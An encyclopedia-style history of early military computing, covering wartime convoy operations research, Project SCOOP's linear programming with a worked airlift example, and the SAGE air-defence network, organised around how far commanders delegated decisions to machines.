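# Early military computing in tactics and resource allocation, and the failures blamed on delegated decisions

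## What computers were asked to do for commanders

Electronic computers entered military service at the end of the Second World War, first for artillery calculations. Over the next half-century armed forces, above all those of the United States, also used them to draw up budgets and supply schedules, steer fighters towards incoming bombers, rate the security of Vietnamese villages, find targets for air strikes and watch for nuclear attack. Several of these systems failed, and some of the failures killed people. Critics have often blamed commanders for letting machines make decisions that were theirs to make. Whether commanders had done so varies by case and depends on what the machine produced and what a person had to do before any action followed.

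Decision aids and delegated decisions both existed before the electronic computer. A decision aid is a system whose output informs or recommends a choice that a person makes. A delegated decision is a choice that takes effect unless a person steps in, or with no person involved.

### Operations research and the size of convoys

Commanders began receiving calculated results through operations research, the use of measurement and mathematics to improve military or industrial operations. Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, trace the field to the late 1930s, when British air force officers and civilian scientists worked out together how the new radar could guide fighters to enemy aircraft. During the Second World War, the United States Navy set up its own group under the physicist Philip Morse, with the chemist George Kimball as his deputy. Morse and Kimball (1951), in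 *Methods of Operations Research*, wrote that the analyst advises but "does not and should not make the decision". They argued that politics, morale and tradition also bear on most decisions, and that only the officer in charge can weigh what nobody can express in numbers.

The size of Atlantic convoys was one of their cases. German submarines (U-boats) were sinking merchant ships at a rate the Allies could not easily sustain, so the navies made the ships sail in groups escorted by warships. Few warships were available, and the navies had to choose between many small convoys and a few large ones. A large convoy looks like a large target, and *Safety in Numbers Calculating Probabilities for Convoys* traces the British Admiralty's early hostility to convoys in the First World War to fear of that risk.

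Navy analysts studied 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Their results appear in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of *Report No. 51*, the Operations Evaluation Group's statistical review of the Atlantic campaign. Excluding stragglers, losses averaged 0.9 ships for convoys of 10 to 29 merchant ships and 1.0 for convoys of 30 to 49 and of 50 to 69. Convoys in all three size groups had about the same number of escorts, six or seven.

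If 180 ships crossed in nine convoys of 20, they would lose about eight ships, or 4.5 per cent. In three convoys of 60, they would lose three, or 1.7 per cent, and would need about 20 escorts instead of nearly 60. The useful figure was the share of all crossing ships that the U-boats sank. Morse and Kimball remark that anyone who looked only at sinkings per attack, which were the same for large and small convoys, might carelessly conclude that size did not matter.

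The case for large convoys is partly geometrical. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can pass through only three or four columns of ships, so adding more columns doesn't give it more ships to hit. Grouping ships also leaves submarines fewer objects to find. The Navy analysts assumed that the distance at which a submarine detects a convoy of *n* ships grows roughly as the cube root of *n*. A submarine can then detect a convoy of 64 ships from four times as far away as a single ship, but there is one object to find instead of 64, so submarines make a sixteenth as many contacts (in general, *n* to the power −2/3). Large convoys are also easier to escort, because escorts guard the edge while the merchant ships fill the interior. If a convoy triples in size and keeps its spacing, its perimeter grows only by a factor of about 1.7. According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's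 book *Blackett's War*, the British physicist Patrick Blackett first argued for large convoys from the statistics, and another analyst later added the argument about the perimeter.

The Navy analysts' theory agreed only loosely with the record. They calculated that a ship in a convoy of 30 ran a tenth of the risk of a ship sailing alone. The observed losses in early 1942 were 4 per cent a month in convoy and 20 per cent for ships sailing independently, so the risk in convoy was a fifth of the risk alone. The analysts attributed the gap to wolf packs, in which one U-boat calls others to a convoy. An average of two boats per contact would account for it exactly. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the losses, and they conceded that the agreement did not prove their account of the mechanism.

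Morse and Kimball report that the authorities enlarged the convoys, and that the gain exceeded the forecast because each convoy then had more escorts and the U-boats moved elsewhere. The calculation was not the only reason for the Allies' success. Walton, in a history of the analysts at the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, attributes the German withdrawal of May 1943 to the growing strength of land-based aircraft, escort carriers and surface escorts, and notes that codebreaking played an enormous part in the campaign.

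Retellings tend to exaggerate such successes. At the start of the war, aircraft crews set their depth charges to explode 100 or 150 feet down. According to an account from Lancaster University, planners had worked out how deep a U-boat could dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion. But crews could not aim accurately at a submarine that had dived that far, and one still on the surface was out of reach of the blast. Analysts found that the U-boat was surfaced or partly visible in half of all attacks and recommended 25 feet. Morse and Kimball report a predicted gain of at least threefold over the 50-foot setting then in use, and an actual gain of "more than 2" within a few months. A HistoryNet article says effectiveness instantly rose fivefold. Walton gives a still larger increase, from 2 or 3 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats being lethal in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944,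 but explosives and aiming also improved over those three years.

### What the calculation counts

The Allies wanted convoys to deliver cargo as well as save ships. Convoys deliver cargo slowly because ships wait in port for the group to form and then keep to its pace. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* reports that, in a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, convoyed ships carried 69 per cent of what they could have carried alone. Independent ships therefore deliver more at first, but they lose this advantage as U-boats sink them. At the loss rates above, the convoyed fleet delivers more per month after about three months, and more in total after six or seven. A planner who wants the most cargo should therefore let ships sail alone only when expecting a short war.

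The objective function of a calculation is the quantity to be maximized or minimized. Here the best policy changes with the objective function and with a guess about the length of the war, even though the data are identical. Neither comes from the arithmetic, so somebody has to choose them first, and the choice is easy to overlook once the results are on paper.

Planners often count a proxy measure, something related to what matters, because nobody can count the thing itself or nobody has yet tried. Early in the war the British put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and for nearly a year officials argued over whether the guns justified their cost. The gunners shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, a poor return, but this was only a proxy for how well the guns protected ships. When analysts compared ships that fired with ships that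 did not, they found that gunfire spoiled the attackers' aim and that firing ships escaped more often. Morse and Kimball say that this settled the argument. The data for the better measure were in the casualty records, but such data will not always be available.

### Dividing resources, and fighting

Commanders wanted calculations for two different jobs. Resource allocation means dividing aircraft, money or bombs among competing uses, usually over weeks or years. Tactics means choosing an action against a particular enemy, often within minutes.

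In the second half of 1942, Coastal Command faced a small allocation problem: its crews could guard convoys or hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay. The Allies could also bomb the ports where the U-boats refitted. Morse and Kimball converted each use into merchant ships saved per hundred sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

| Use of 100 sorties | Merchant ships saved |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat | about 30 |
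| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The conversions are rough. The Germans lost an estimated 15 months of U-boat time at sea to 1,100 sorties against the bases, and a boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the sorties saved about 12 ships. A hundred sorties over the Bay sank half a U-boat on average and delayed others, and the analysts valued each sunken boat at six to eight merchant ships. They also advised treating two options as equal unless they differed by a factor of about three. By that rule the second and third rows are tied, although Morse and Kimball rank them. The first row is far ahead, but U-boats threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time, so a commander had to use spare aircraft elsewhere.

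A plan for one kind of aircraft and four uses fits on a sheet of paper, but an air force has thousands of items that depend on one another. Pilots need trainers, for example, and trainers need fuel. Blackett, as Gass and Assad relate, distrusted elaborate mathematics and thought that a wise analyst looked for results too obvious to need it. After the war, planners working on that larger scale turned to linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear functions of the amounts chosen. Systems analysis followed, which compares whole alternative forces or weapons by cost and computed effectiveness. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, distinguishes operations research, which supported commanders, from systems analysis, which supported the Pentagon offices that set policy and bought weapons.

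Tactical problems leave no time for a study, and they depend on measurements that arrive during the fight, when a wrong one does harm at once. In the last year of the Pacific war, American ships picked up approaching Japanese aircraft at more than 75 miles and sent fighters to meet them, but too many of the fighters found nothing. Morse and Kimball attribute this to badly aligned antennas and undertrained operators, which in a number of cases made the reported height wrong by more than 1,000 feet. Officers made the decisions themselves, without delegating any to the radar, but they relied on bad data. The remedy was a calibration test that a ship could run in about three hours.

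### Cards, gun directors and the first electronic machines

Each job already had its own machinery, and allocation used punched cards. A clerk recorded an aircraft, a man or a crate of parts as a pattern of holes in a card, and electromechanical machines sorted and tallied hundreds of cards a minute. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces had a Statistical Control organisation that worked from such records. Robert McNamara, later Secretary of Defense, served in it. The machines totalled what units reported but did not propose how to allocate it.

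Gun directors did the tactical work. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to reach its height, and the target moves in that time, so the gun must aim ahead of it. Operators followed the target through telescopes, and later by radar, while the director's gears, cams and shafts combined its range, direction and speed into an aiming point and a fuse setting. The method relied on the aircraft holding its course and speed until the shell arrived. These machines were analogue computers that represented quantities by the positions of shafts. They gave answers continuously but could solve only the problem they were built to solve.

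The first electronic computers reversed those strengths. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC for the US Army in 1945. It could add about 5,000 times a second and calculate a shell's path in about half a minute, less time than many shells spend in the air, while a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. However, ENIAC's fast memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers. Changing to a new problem originally meant moving cables and resetting switches by hand, which could take days, and data came in on punched cards at a couple of cards a second.

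Machines of the early 1950s kept their instructions in memory alongside the data, so they could switch jobs quickly, but memory was scarce. UNIVAC I, first delivered in 1951, held 1,000 words of twelve characters, about as much text as four or five printed pages. Everything else was stored on magnetic tape, which the machine had to read in order. This was fine for planning next year's supplies, since the program could run for several hours without harm. But UNIVAC I was no use against an approaching bomber, because it did not take in radar signals as they arrived. Early electronic computers therefore went to planners, while mechanical directors continued to aim guns.

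### Four ways a computed result enters a decision

The amount of calculation a system does is a poor guide to how much people have delegated to it. A better guide is what must happen between the result and the action, and there are four possibilities.

1. The result informs a planner, as when an air commander reads how many ships each kind of sortie saves and then divides his squadrons as he thinks best.
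2. The result recommends one action, as when a bombsight moves a needle that tells the pilot which way to steer, and the pilot steers.
3. The result triggers an action unless someone stops it, as when the same bombsight drives the autopilot and the pilot can only let it run or switch it off.
4. The result acts alone, as when a homing torpedo turns towards the sound of a propeller after the aircraft that dropped it has flown on.

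Systems at the first two levels are decision aids, and those at the last two make delegated decisions. American patrol aircraft in the Pacific in 1945 used a radar bombsight in both ways. Some crews had connected it to the autopilot, while on other aircraft the pilot followed an indicator. Morse and Kimball report that the connected aircraft did better. This is weak evidence that delegation helped, because those aircraft were largely of a different type, calibration varied, and most crews had made only three or four practice drops. The comparison also concerned only steering, since men still chose which ship to attack.

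A level on this scale describes the formal arrangement, and practice can drift from it. A gun crew that turns its wheels to match the director's pointers is at the second level, but its consent adds little because it has no other estimate of where the aircraft will be and no time to make one. Psychologists call one form of this drift automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking or to miss what the computer does not report. Experimenters began to measure it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s.

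Commanders have also distrusted equipment wrongly. Many American submarine captains became convinced that their aircraft-warning radar was attracting Japanese aircraft, because they saw more aircraft with the set on than with it off. Morse and Kimball found 1.3 to 1.4 times as many sightings with the radar on. The radar could detect aircraft 1.4 times as far away as a lookout could, so the extra sightings were of aircraft that had been there all along.

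## Project SCOOP: planning the Air Force by linear programming

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force in 1947, still planned with desk calculators and punched-card machines. For each new deployment, the staff had to calculate, stage by stage, how many crews to train, how much fuel to ship and which spare parts to buy. Each amount depended on others, so changing one assumption meant repeating much of the work. Planners therefore could not make last-minute changes, according to *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), an article from the American operations research society INFORMS that includes recollections by two of the project's mathematicians, Saul Gass and Alex Orden.

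Marshall Wood, one of the planners, described the scale of the job in a 1951 talk, quoted in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)* by Cottle, Johnson and Wets. The Air Force had more than a million people in about a thousand occupations and ten thousand units, at over three hundred major locations. They used about a million kinds of supplies and equipment, at a total cost of more than $15 billion a year.

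The mathematician George Dantzig had spent the war in the Statistical Control organisation and knew the old methods well. In 1946 two Pentagon colleagues, one of them Wood, challenged him to mechanise those methods. In June 1947 the service set up a task force to do this, which took the name Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs, in October 1948. In military usage a "program" was a schedule of training, supply and deployment. The "programming" in linear programming comes from this usage, not from computer code.

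### From ground rules to an objective

Dantzig began with the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who had drawn up a table of how much each American industry bought from every other. Leontief's table allowed only one way of making each product and described an economy in a steady state. The Air Force needed a plan that changed over time, and it often had several ways of doing the same job.

Dantzig therefore built his model from activities and items. An activity is something the Air Force can do, such as flying a cargo flight or training a pilot. An item is anything that an activity uses up or produces, such as fuel, mechanics' time or trained pilots. Dantzig and Wood (1949), in *Programming of Interdependent Activities*, defined planning as drawing up a schedule of such actions that takes an organisation from one state to another. In a second paper under the same title, Dantzig (1949)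 gave the rules for combining activities. Each one uses and produces items in fixed proportions, so twice as many flights burn twice as much fuel, and nobody can carry out a negative amount of an activity. The problem then has a standard form:

- maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ
- while keeping aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ for every item i
- with every x at zero or above.

Here xⱼ is the amount of activity j, and cⱼ is the value of one unit of it. One unit uses aᵢⱼ units of item i, and bᵢ units of that item are available. If the activity produces the item, as pilot training produces pilots, aᵢⱼ is negative.

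Dantzig added the first line of the model, the objective function, last. His first version had only the limits, which usually leave an astronomical number of workable plans. In *Linear Programming*, a memoir first published in 1991, he recalled that planners had always narrowed these down by following ground rules issued by those in authority. He thought such rules tended to turn into goals. Asked how to win a war, he wrote, an Air Force general might say to build a great fleet of bombers, and his staff would then make rules about building bombers. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to replace the rules with an explicit objective. But a linear objective has to be a sum of countable things, such as tons delivered, and these are usually means to an end as well.

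The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had reached much the same idea in 1939, while advising a plywood trust on the use of its machines. Dantzig did not know of this work. According to Gass's obituary of Dantzig, *The Life and Times of the Father of Linear Programming* (INFORMS, 2005), Soviet critics told Kantorovich that mathematics in economics was a tool for apologists of capitalism.

Dantzig met a different objection when he presented the model to a meeting of economists and statisticians. The statistician Harold Hotelling said, "But we all know the world is nonlinear." The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the model if their problem satisfied the axioms and not use it otherwise. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations planners meet. For example,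 if fuel use per flight rises as an airfield gets crowded, a planner can treat the first hundred flights and the next hundred as separate activities with different fuel needs.

### An airlift with two kinds of aircraft

A small example, with invented figures, shows how the method works. Two types of aircraft carry supplies into a besieged city. A large aircraft carries 10 tons and a small one 3 tons. The planner has to choose how many flights a day each type makes, L for large and S for small, within three limits:

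- The city's airfields can take 500 landings a day, so L + S ≤ 500.
- Mechanics can work 1,100 hours a day. A flight by a large aircraft needs 4 hours of their time and a flight by a small one needs 1, so 4L + S ≤ 1,100.
- There are enough large aircraft for 250 flights a day, so L ≤ 250.

The planner wants to deliver as many tons as possible, which means maximising 10L + 3S.

On a graph with L on one axis and S on the other, the workable plans fill a five-sided area with straight edges. Tonnage changes at a constant rate in any direction across this area, so there is always a corner that no other plan beats, and the planner only needs to check the corners. But a larger problem has far too many corners to check. Dantzig gave the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible solutions.

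The simplex method, which Dantzig proposed in the summer of 1947, avoids this by moving from one corner to a better one next to it. For the airlift, it works as follows.

1. Start at a corner that certainly works, such as no flights and no tons.
2. Increase the activity that adds most per unit. A large flight adds 10 tons, so raise L until a limit stops it. The number of large aircraft does so at 250 flights, and the plan delivers 2,500 tons.
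3. Look for another improvement. The mechanics have 100 hours left, enough for 100 small flights, which bring the total to 2,800 tons.
4. The mechanics now have no time to spare, but the planner can still swap flights. Cancelling one large flight loses 10 tons and frees 4 hours, enough for four small flights that carry 12 tons. Each swap takes up three more landings, and 150 are free, so the planner can make 50 swaps. The plan is now 200 large flights and 300 small ones, delivering 2,900 tons.
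5. Check the remaining moves. Undoing a swap loses 2 tons. With the airfields full, replacing a large flight by one small flight loses 7. Neither helps, so stop.

Because the area has no dents or holes, a corner that is at least as good as both its neighbours is at least as good as every other plan, so the search can safely stop here.

Suppose instead that fuel for the departure bases is also scarce, and that the planner wants to maximise the tons delivered minus the tons of fuel burned. A large aircraft burns 2 tons a flight and a small one 1.5, so a large flight adds a net 8 tons and a small one 1.5. The first three steps are the same. In the fourth, each swap would now lose 8 tons and gain 6, so the planner stops one corner earlier, at 250 large flights and 100 small ones.

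| Large flights | Small flights | Tons delivered | Tons delivered minus fuel burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 250 | 100 | 2,800 | **2,150** |
| 200 | 300 | **2,900** | 2,050 |
| 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 750 |

The choice of objective also affects what the planner should ask for next. Under the first objective, the airfields are full and some large aircraft are idle, so more landing capacity would help but more large aircraft would not. Under the second, more large aircraft would help but more landing capacity would not, because every large aircraft is in use and the airfields have room for another 150 landings.

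Dantzig at first rejected moving along the edges because he expected it to take too many steps on a large problem. He changed his mind after looking at the geometry differently, and he and his colleagues took nearly a year to realise how powerful the method was. Cottle and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of steps is about one and a half times the number of limits. Mathematicians later constructed artificial problems on which the number of steps grows exponentially, but the method was fast enough on practical problems to stay in general use.

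### What the machines could solve

The first large test, in 1947, was the economist George Stigler's problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. It had nine equations and 77 unknowns, and solving it on desk calculators took about 120 man-days. The results convinced the Air Force comptroller, Edwin Rawlings, that better machines were worth paying for. The Air Force gave $400,000 to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, which used it to support several computers, including its own SEAC.

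| Problem | Size | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet test, 1947 | 9 equations, 77 unknowns | Desk calculators | about 120 man-days |
| Air Force deployment, 1951 | 48 equations, 71 variables | SEAC | 18 hours |
| Spare-parts supply, 1952 | 45 variables | IBM card-programmed calculator | 8 hours |
| Diet test again, 1953 | 9 equations, 77 unknowns | IBM 701 | 12 minutes |

The third row comes from Vahrenkamp's *Mathematical Management* (2019), a critical history of operations research, and the others come from Gass and from Cottle and colleagues. The run on SEAC was long partly because the machine had little memory. A full table of coefficients for the deployment problem has 3,408 entries, but SEAC's internal memory held 512 words, with magnetic tape for the rest.

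In June 1952 the Air Force accepted a UNIVAC I, which it had installed in the basement of the Pentagon. Gass says the machine's linear programming code could handle 250 equations and 500 variables, and that planners used it for many deployment and scheduling problems. This was still far too small for the Air Force's requirements, which Murray Geisler, another member of the project, estimated would take about 3,600 variables and 3,600 inequalities. A table of that size has about a hundred times as many entries as the largest one UNIVAC could handle, and by the rule of thumb for steps, the method would have to work through it about fourteen times as many times.

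Military planning problems become large when they extend over time. The airlift example covered flights for a single day, but an airlift lasting a year needs new pilots, and a pilot who is teaching students one month is not flying cargo that month. Each month needs its own set of activities and limits, and some activities in one month supply items to the next.

The Soviet blockade of West Berlin, which began less than a year after Dantzig devised the simplex method, presented this kind of problem. The Western allies flew in more than two million tons of supplies over 463 days. The SCOOP group built a linear programming model of the operation, reduced the fleet to two types of aircraft and looked for the cheapest schedule, accounting for fuel, crews and spare engines. Vahrenkamp reports that the group presented the model at conferences as a teaching example and that nobody used it to plan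 the airlift day to day. His paper has errors, such as placing the project at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research contractor, and he is arguing that operations research had little practical use. Still, his account fits the machines of the time, since SEAC first solved a problem of 48 equations in 1951, two years after the airlift ended.

Dantzig was optimistic in August 1948, when he told the Air Staff that a leading economist privately believed Air Force technicians had solved one of the fundamental problems of economics. By 1957 he acknowledged that planners had recognised "at an early date" that no foreseeable computer could prepare detailed Air Force programs by linear programming.

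### The triangular procedure

The planners could not have both detail and optimisation, so they gave up optimisation. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a history of military-funded economics, describes how they broke the problem into "triangular" models, which produced monthly requirements for bombs, fuel, ammunition, spare parts and personnel.

In a triangular model, the planner orders the calculations so that each uses only earlier results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a war plan calls for 1,000 bomber sorties in the sixth month. If a crew flies ten sorties a month, the Air Force needs 100 crews. If training takes three months and one instructor can train five crews, it needs 20 instructors in the third month, and their flying hours determine the training fuel. When the equations are written as a table, the coefficients form a triangle because no line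 depends on a later one. A computer can work down the list once, without searching.

This made very large models possible. Orden recalled models of about 25,000 activities in 36 time stages, or roughly 900,000 variables, 1,800 times as many as the UNIVAC linear programming code could handle. Planners could now recalculate a whole plan when an assumption changed, with the kind of speed Dantzig's colleagues had asked him for in 1946.

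But the procedure does not compare alternatives. The planner must decide in advance how the Air Force will do each job, usually by a rule. In the airlift example, a sensible rule would be to use all the large aircraft first and then fill the mechanics' remaining time with small ones. This gives 2,800 tons, 100 short of the best plan. The planner could not know this, because the calculation contains no objective to measure the plan against. In practice the project had brought back the ground rules that Dantzig wanted to replace, now written as coefficients in a computer program.

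### Who decided

Officers and civilian leaders decided what kind of war to prepare for, and the computers then calculated the consequences of that decision. According to Klein, the largest calculations, for a third world war, began with a war plan based on strategic guidance from the top of the Department of Defense. The planners then worked out what the Air Force would need to carry out the plan, and finally what American industry would have to produce.

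In their published recollections, Dantzig, Gass and Orden mention no plan that took effect without approval, but they do not describe how approval worked, so this evidence is indirect. Still, the output was a list of requirements for men, training and supplies, and people had to do the recruiting and buying. On the scale set out earlier, the triangular models informed planners and the linear programs at most recommended a plan. But an officer could hardly check each of 25,000 activities, so his approval may have meant little for the details.

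Accounts differ on how much the recommendations mattered. Gass says that planners solved many Air Force problems on UNIVAC, while Vahrenkamp says that applications of Dantzig's model within the project remain unknown. Both could be right, since planners may have solved problems without acting on the answers. Orden recalls that the project's substantive planning work centred on triangular models, which suggests that optimisation had a limited part in the Air Force's actual plans.

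People could also overrule the whole project. Its members had been building an input-output model of the American economy to plan for wartime mobilisation. In 1953 Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, closed Project SCOOP while cutting the budget and eliminating programs that resembled central planning.

### What outlasted the project

The project's most visible successes came outside the Pentagon. In 1949 it funded research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh on planning within firms. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper worked there with Bob Mellon, an engineer at Gulf Oil's Philadelphia refinery, on blending aviation gasoline. At first the calculation needed a trained mathematician at every stage, because the simplex method can stall at a corner where more limits meet than are needed to define it. Charnes found a general way round this, and the calculation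 became mechanical. Oil companies soon adopted linear programming. Klein attributes their early lead partly to refinery problems needing less computing capacity than the Air Force's.

Some of the project's analysts used other methods to choose spare parts for emergency kits that aircraft could carry to bases around the world. Dantzig moved in 1952 to RAND, where other analysts were applying systems analysis to bomber forces. He worked there on solving large linear programs by exploiting their structure. In the 1980s and 1990s the Air Force used a linear program to evaluate possible nuclear exchanges and arms treaty positions, according to its *Nomination of the United States Air Force for the 2017 INFORMS Prize*, a document written to win an award. Computers also helped plan the movement of forces to the 1991 Gulf War.

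Choosing the objective did not become easier as computers improved. Dantzig (1983) observed in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that real planning tends to be ad hoc because so many special-interest groups are involved. In the airlift example, the city's governor would prefer the first objective and the officer in charge of fuel the second, and the simplex method can't determine which to use.

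The method also depends on good data. The best plan usually reaches several limits at once, with nothing in reserve. If the mechanics in the airlift really need five hours for each large flight instead of four, the plan that maximises tonnage calls for 1,300 hours of work a day when only 1,100 are available. For this reason, two of the Carnegie researchers, Herbert Simon and Charles Holt, looked instead for rules that would let a firm adjust its production as conditions changed, much as a thermostat adjusts a furnace, without first predicting the future and calculating the best response to it.

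Orden thought the project had achieved its ambition, because planners could now apply the simplex method to problems as large as the old triangular models. Dantzig disagreed, writing in his 1991 memoir that his original problem of planning over time was still unsolved, particularly when the future is uncertain.

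## SAGE: a computer network to direct air defence

Air defence commanders had only minutes to act, whereas Project SCOOP's planners could wait hours for a computer to finish. In the 1950s the US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) to help these commanders. It linked radar stations by telephone line to computers that tracked aircraft, helped officers to pick a weapon and worked out its course to the target. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history of American air defence systems, calls it the first networked system of digital computers to do critical work in real time, meaning that the answers came quickly enough to affect the events they described.

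The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and American officers feared mass raids by bombers. According to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a study of a later backup to SAGE, American air defence operators reported each aircraft by voice to neighbouring centres and a higher headquarters. Headquarters ordered interceptors, fighters that go up to meet bombers, to take off. A controller then watched his own radar screen, got the target's height from the operator of a second radar and directed the pilot towards the target by voice. By 1950 this procedure was plainly inadequate, and in 1951 the authorities revived the wartime Ground Observer Corps, whose members watched the sky where there were gaps in the radar.

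Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already built a prototype of the computer, Whirlwind, for the US Navy, which wanted a simulator for training pilots. George Valley and Jay Forrester of MIT supplied the basic ideas for using such a machine in air defence, and IBM manufactured the larger model that went into service, the AN/FSQ-7.

### One aircraft through the system

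*A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by three of SAGE's developers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, described the design when the first centres were nearly ready. The Air Force divided the country into sectors, each run from a "direction centre" by more than a hundred officers and airmen. Every centre had two identical computers so one could always be running. The Boston sector stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea, and its centre was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York.

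When an unexpected aircraft approached the coast, a radar on land, on a ship or on one of the offshore platforms called Texas Towers detected it. The radar station then sent the measurement to the centre over a telephone line as digital pulses, at 1,300 a second.

Several radars could detect the same aircraft, each measuring from its own position, so the computer first converted their reports to one map. If a radar is *a* miles east and *b* miles north of a fixed point, and the aircraft is *r* miles from the radar on compass bearing θ, then the aircraft is about *a* + *r* sin θ miles east and *b* + *r* cos θ miles north of that point. The computer could use successive positions to calculate speed and heading and predict where the next report should fall. A series of reports joined in this way is called a track. The computer repeated many of its routines every few seconds and all of them at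 least once a minute.

The centre next identified the aircraft, using flight plans it held for expected friendly traffic. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, a history of the large air defence exercises, explains that an aircraft counted as peaceful if it kept to its plan, within an allowance for weather and pilot error. If it strayed, controllers tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed, an interceptor went up to look. An operator pointed a light gun, a hand-held light sensor, at the blip on his screen and squeezed the trigger to label it P for pending. In an exercise, the label then changed to F for friendly or K for "faker", a bomber playing the enemy.

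If our aircraft is hostile, an officer has to choose a weapon. His screen can show the tracks, the radar data and the points at which interceptors could meet the target. Gun directors had solved the same kind of problem over a few miles, whereas SAGE did so over hundreds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bomber is 240 miles due north of an interceptor base and flying due east at 600 miles an hour, and that the interceptor flies at 1,000. Ignoring wind and the time taken to climb, they can meet after *t* hours if

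(600*t*)² + 240² = (1,000*t*)²

This gives *t* = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. The bomber will by then be 180 miles further east, so the interceptor must fly 300 miles on a heading about 37 degrees east of north. But if the bomber is flying at 540 miles an hour, the interceptor will arrive 18 miles from it, so the computer has to keep correcting the course as new positions arrive. The corrections went to the aircraft by a digital radio link, or an operator read them to the pilot.

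The officer could also choose a Bomarc, a long-range missile with no pilot. Whether a person could refuse therefore depended on the step and the weapon.

| Step | What the computer did | What a person could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Joined radar reports into tracks | Operators could track by hand |
| Identification | Held the flight plans and displayed the track | Operators made the judgement |
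| Choice of weapon | Displayed possible interceptions | Officers decided whether to commit a weapon, and which |
| Guiding an interceptor | Calculated and sent the course | The pilot could depart from it |
| Guiding a Bomarc | Calculated and sent the course | There was no pilot, so the clear chance to refuse came before launch |

Popular accounts credited the computer with more authority. Popular Electronics' *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956) said that it "determines the best assignments" of weapons and then directs them until the attacker is down. Everett and colleagues wrote that the system needed operators for tactical judgements, such as identification and the commitment of weapons. On the scale set out earlier, SAGE at most recommended an attack, but much of the steering that followed was delegated to the computer.

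The operators still depended heavily on the machine. They saw a selection of the data, and the program could force urgent displays onto their screens. It could also reject an operator's entry and show the reason on a small second screen. Unlike a gun crew matching pointers, an operator could call up radar data and examine it himself, but with many aircraft on the screen he could have done this for only a few.

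### Cost and size

In December 1955 the Air Force planned to build 46 direction centres by 1961, for $1.161 billion. By Volmar's account, the plan shrank to 32 direction centres and 8 "combat centres" with a cheaper, less capable variant of the computer in August 1956, and to 28 and 8 by November 1957. The Air Force eventually built 22 direction centres, three of them with a combat centre attached. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 sites.

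The first sector began operating in 1958. The museum says the system was fully operational in 1963, while the historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, gives 1961. The last centre, at North Bay in Ontario, opened in 1963, but five others had already closed, so the centres were never all running at once. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that the centre at Minot in North Dakota opened in June 1961 and closed in May 1963.

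SAGE cost $2 billion a year by 1962, when the Secretary of Defense decided to reduce the network. Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the whole project. The original budget was for construction, and the later figures appear to include running costs, so the difference between them is not simply an overrun.

### What the exercises found

The largest tests were three exercises called Sky Shield, which the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, held between 1960 and 1962. The authorities grounded civil aircraft across both countries while bombers of the US Strategic Air Command played the Soviet force. In the first, on 10 September 1960, about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties against 310 bombers. The second, in October 1961, lasted twelve hours and involved about 50 per cent more sorties. Eight British Vulcan bombers took part, and the defenders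 found only one. An American B-52 disappeared over the Atlantic with its crew of eight. In the third, in September 1962, the air force also sent up 319 light jets to practise clearing civil traffic from the sky, all of which landed within 72 minutes.

NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, declined to give a score, and most of the results stayed secret until 1997. Smithsonian magazine reports that nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection, and that 40 per cent of those detected later evaded tracking by changing formation or height. The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, an Air National Guard account, gives an interception rate of about 25 per cent for the second exercise, and may draw on the same disclosures.

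Those figures suggest that most of the loss came before anyone had to choose a weapon. Of every hundred bombers at low altitude, the radars would have found slightly more than fifty and kept track of slightly more than thirty. Without a track, the computer could not calculate where an interceptor should meet a bomber, so an officer could not send one there. SAGE tracked aircraft for less than a third of the total distance they flew within radar coverage.

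The interception rate is a poor forecast of what would have happened in a war. Kuter said the exercise was "by no means, a contest between offensive and defensive forces" and that safety rules distorted the results. Some bombers flew lower than their orders allowed, but NORAD acknowledged that real attackers would fly lower still. The defenders also knew the date in advance.

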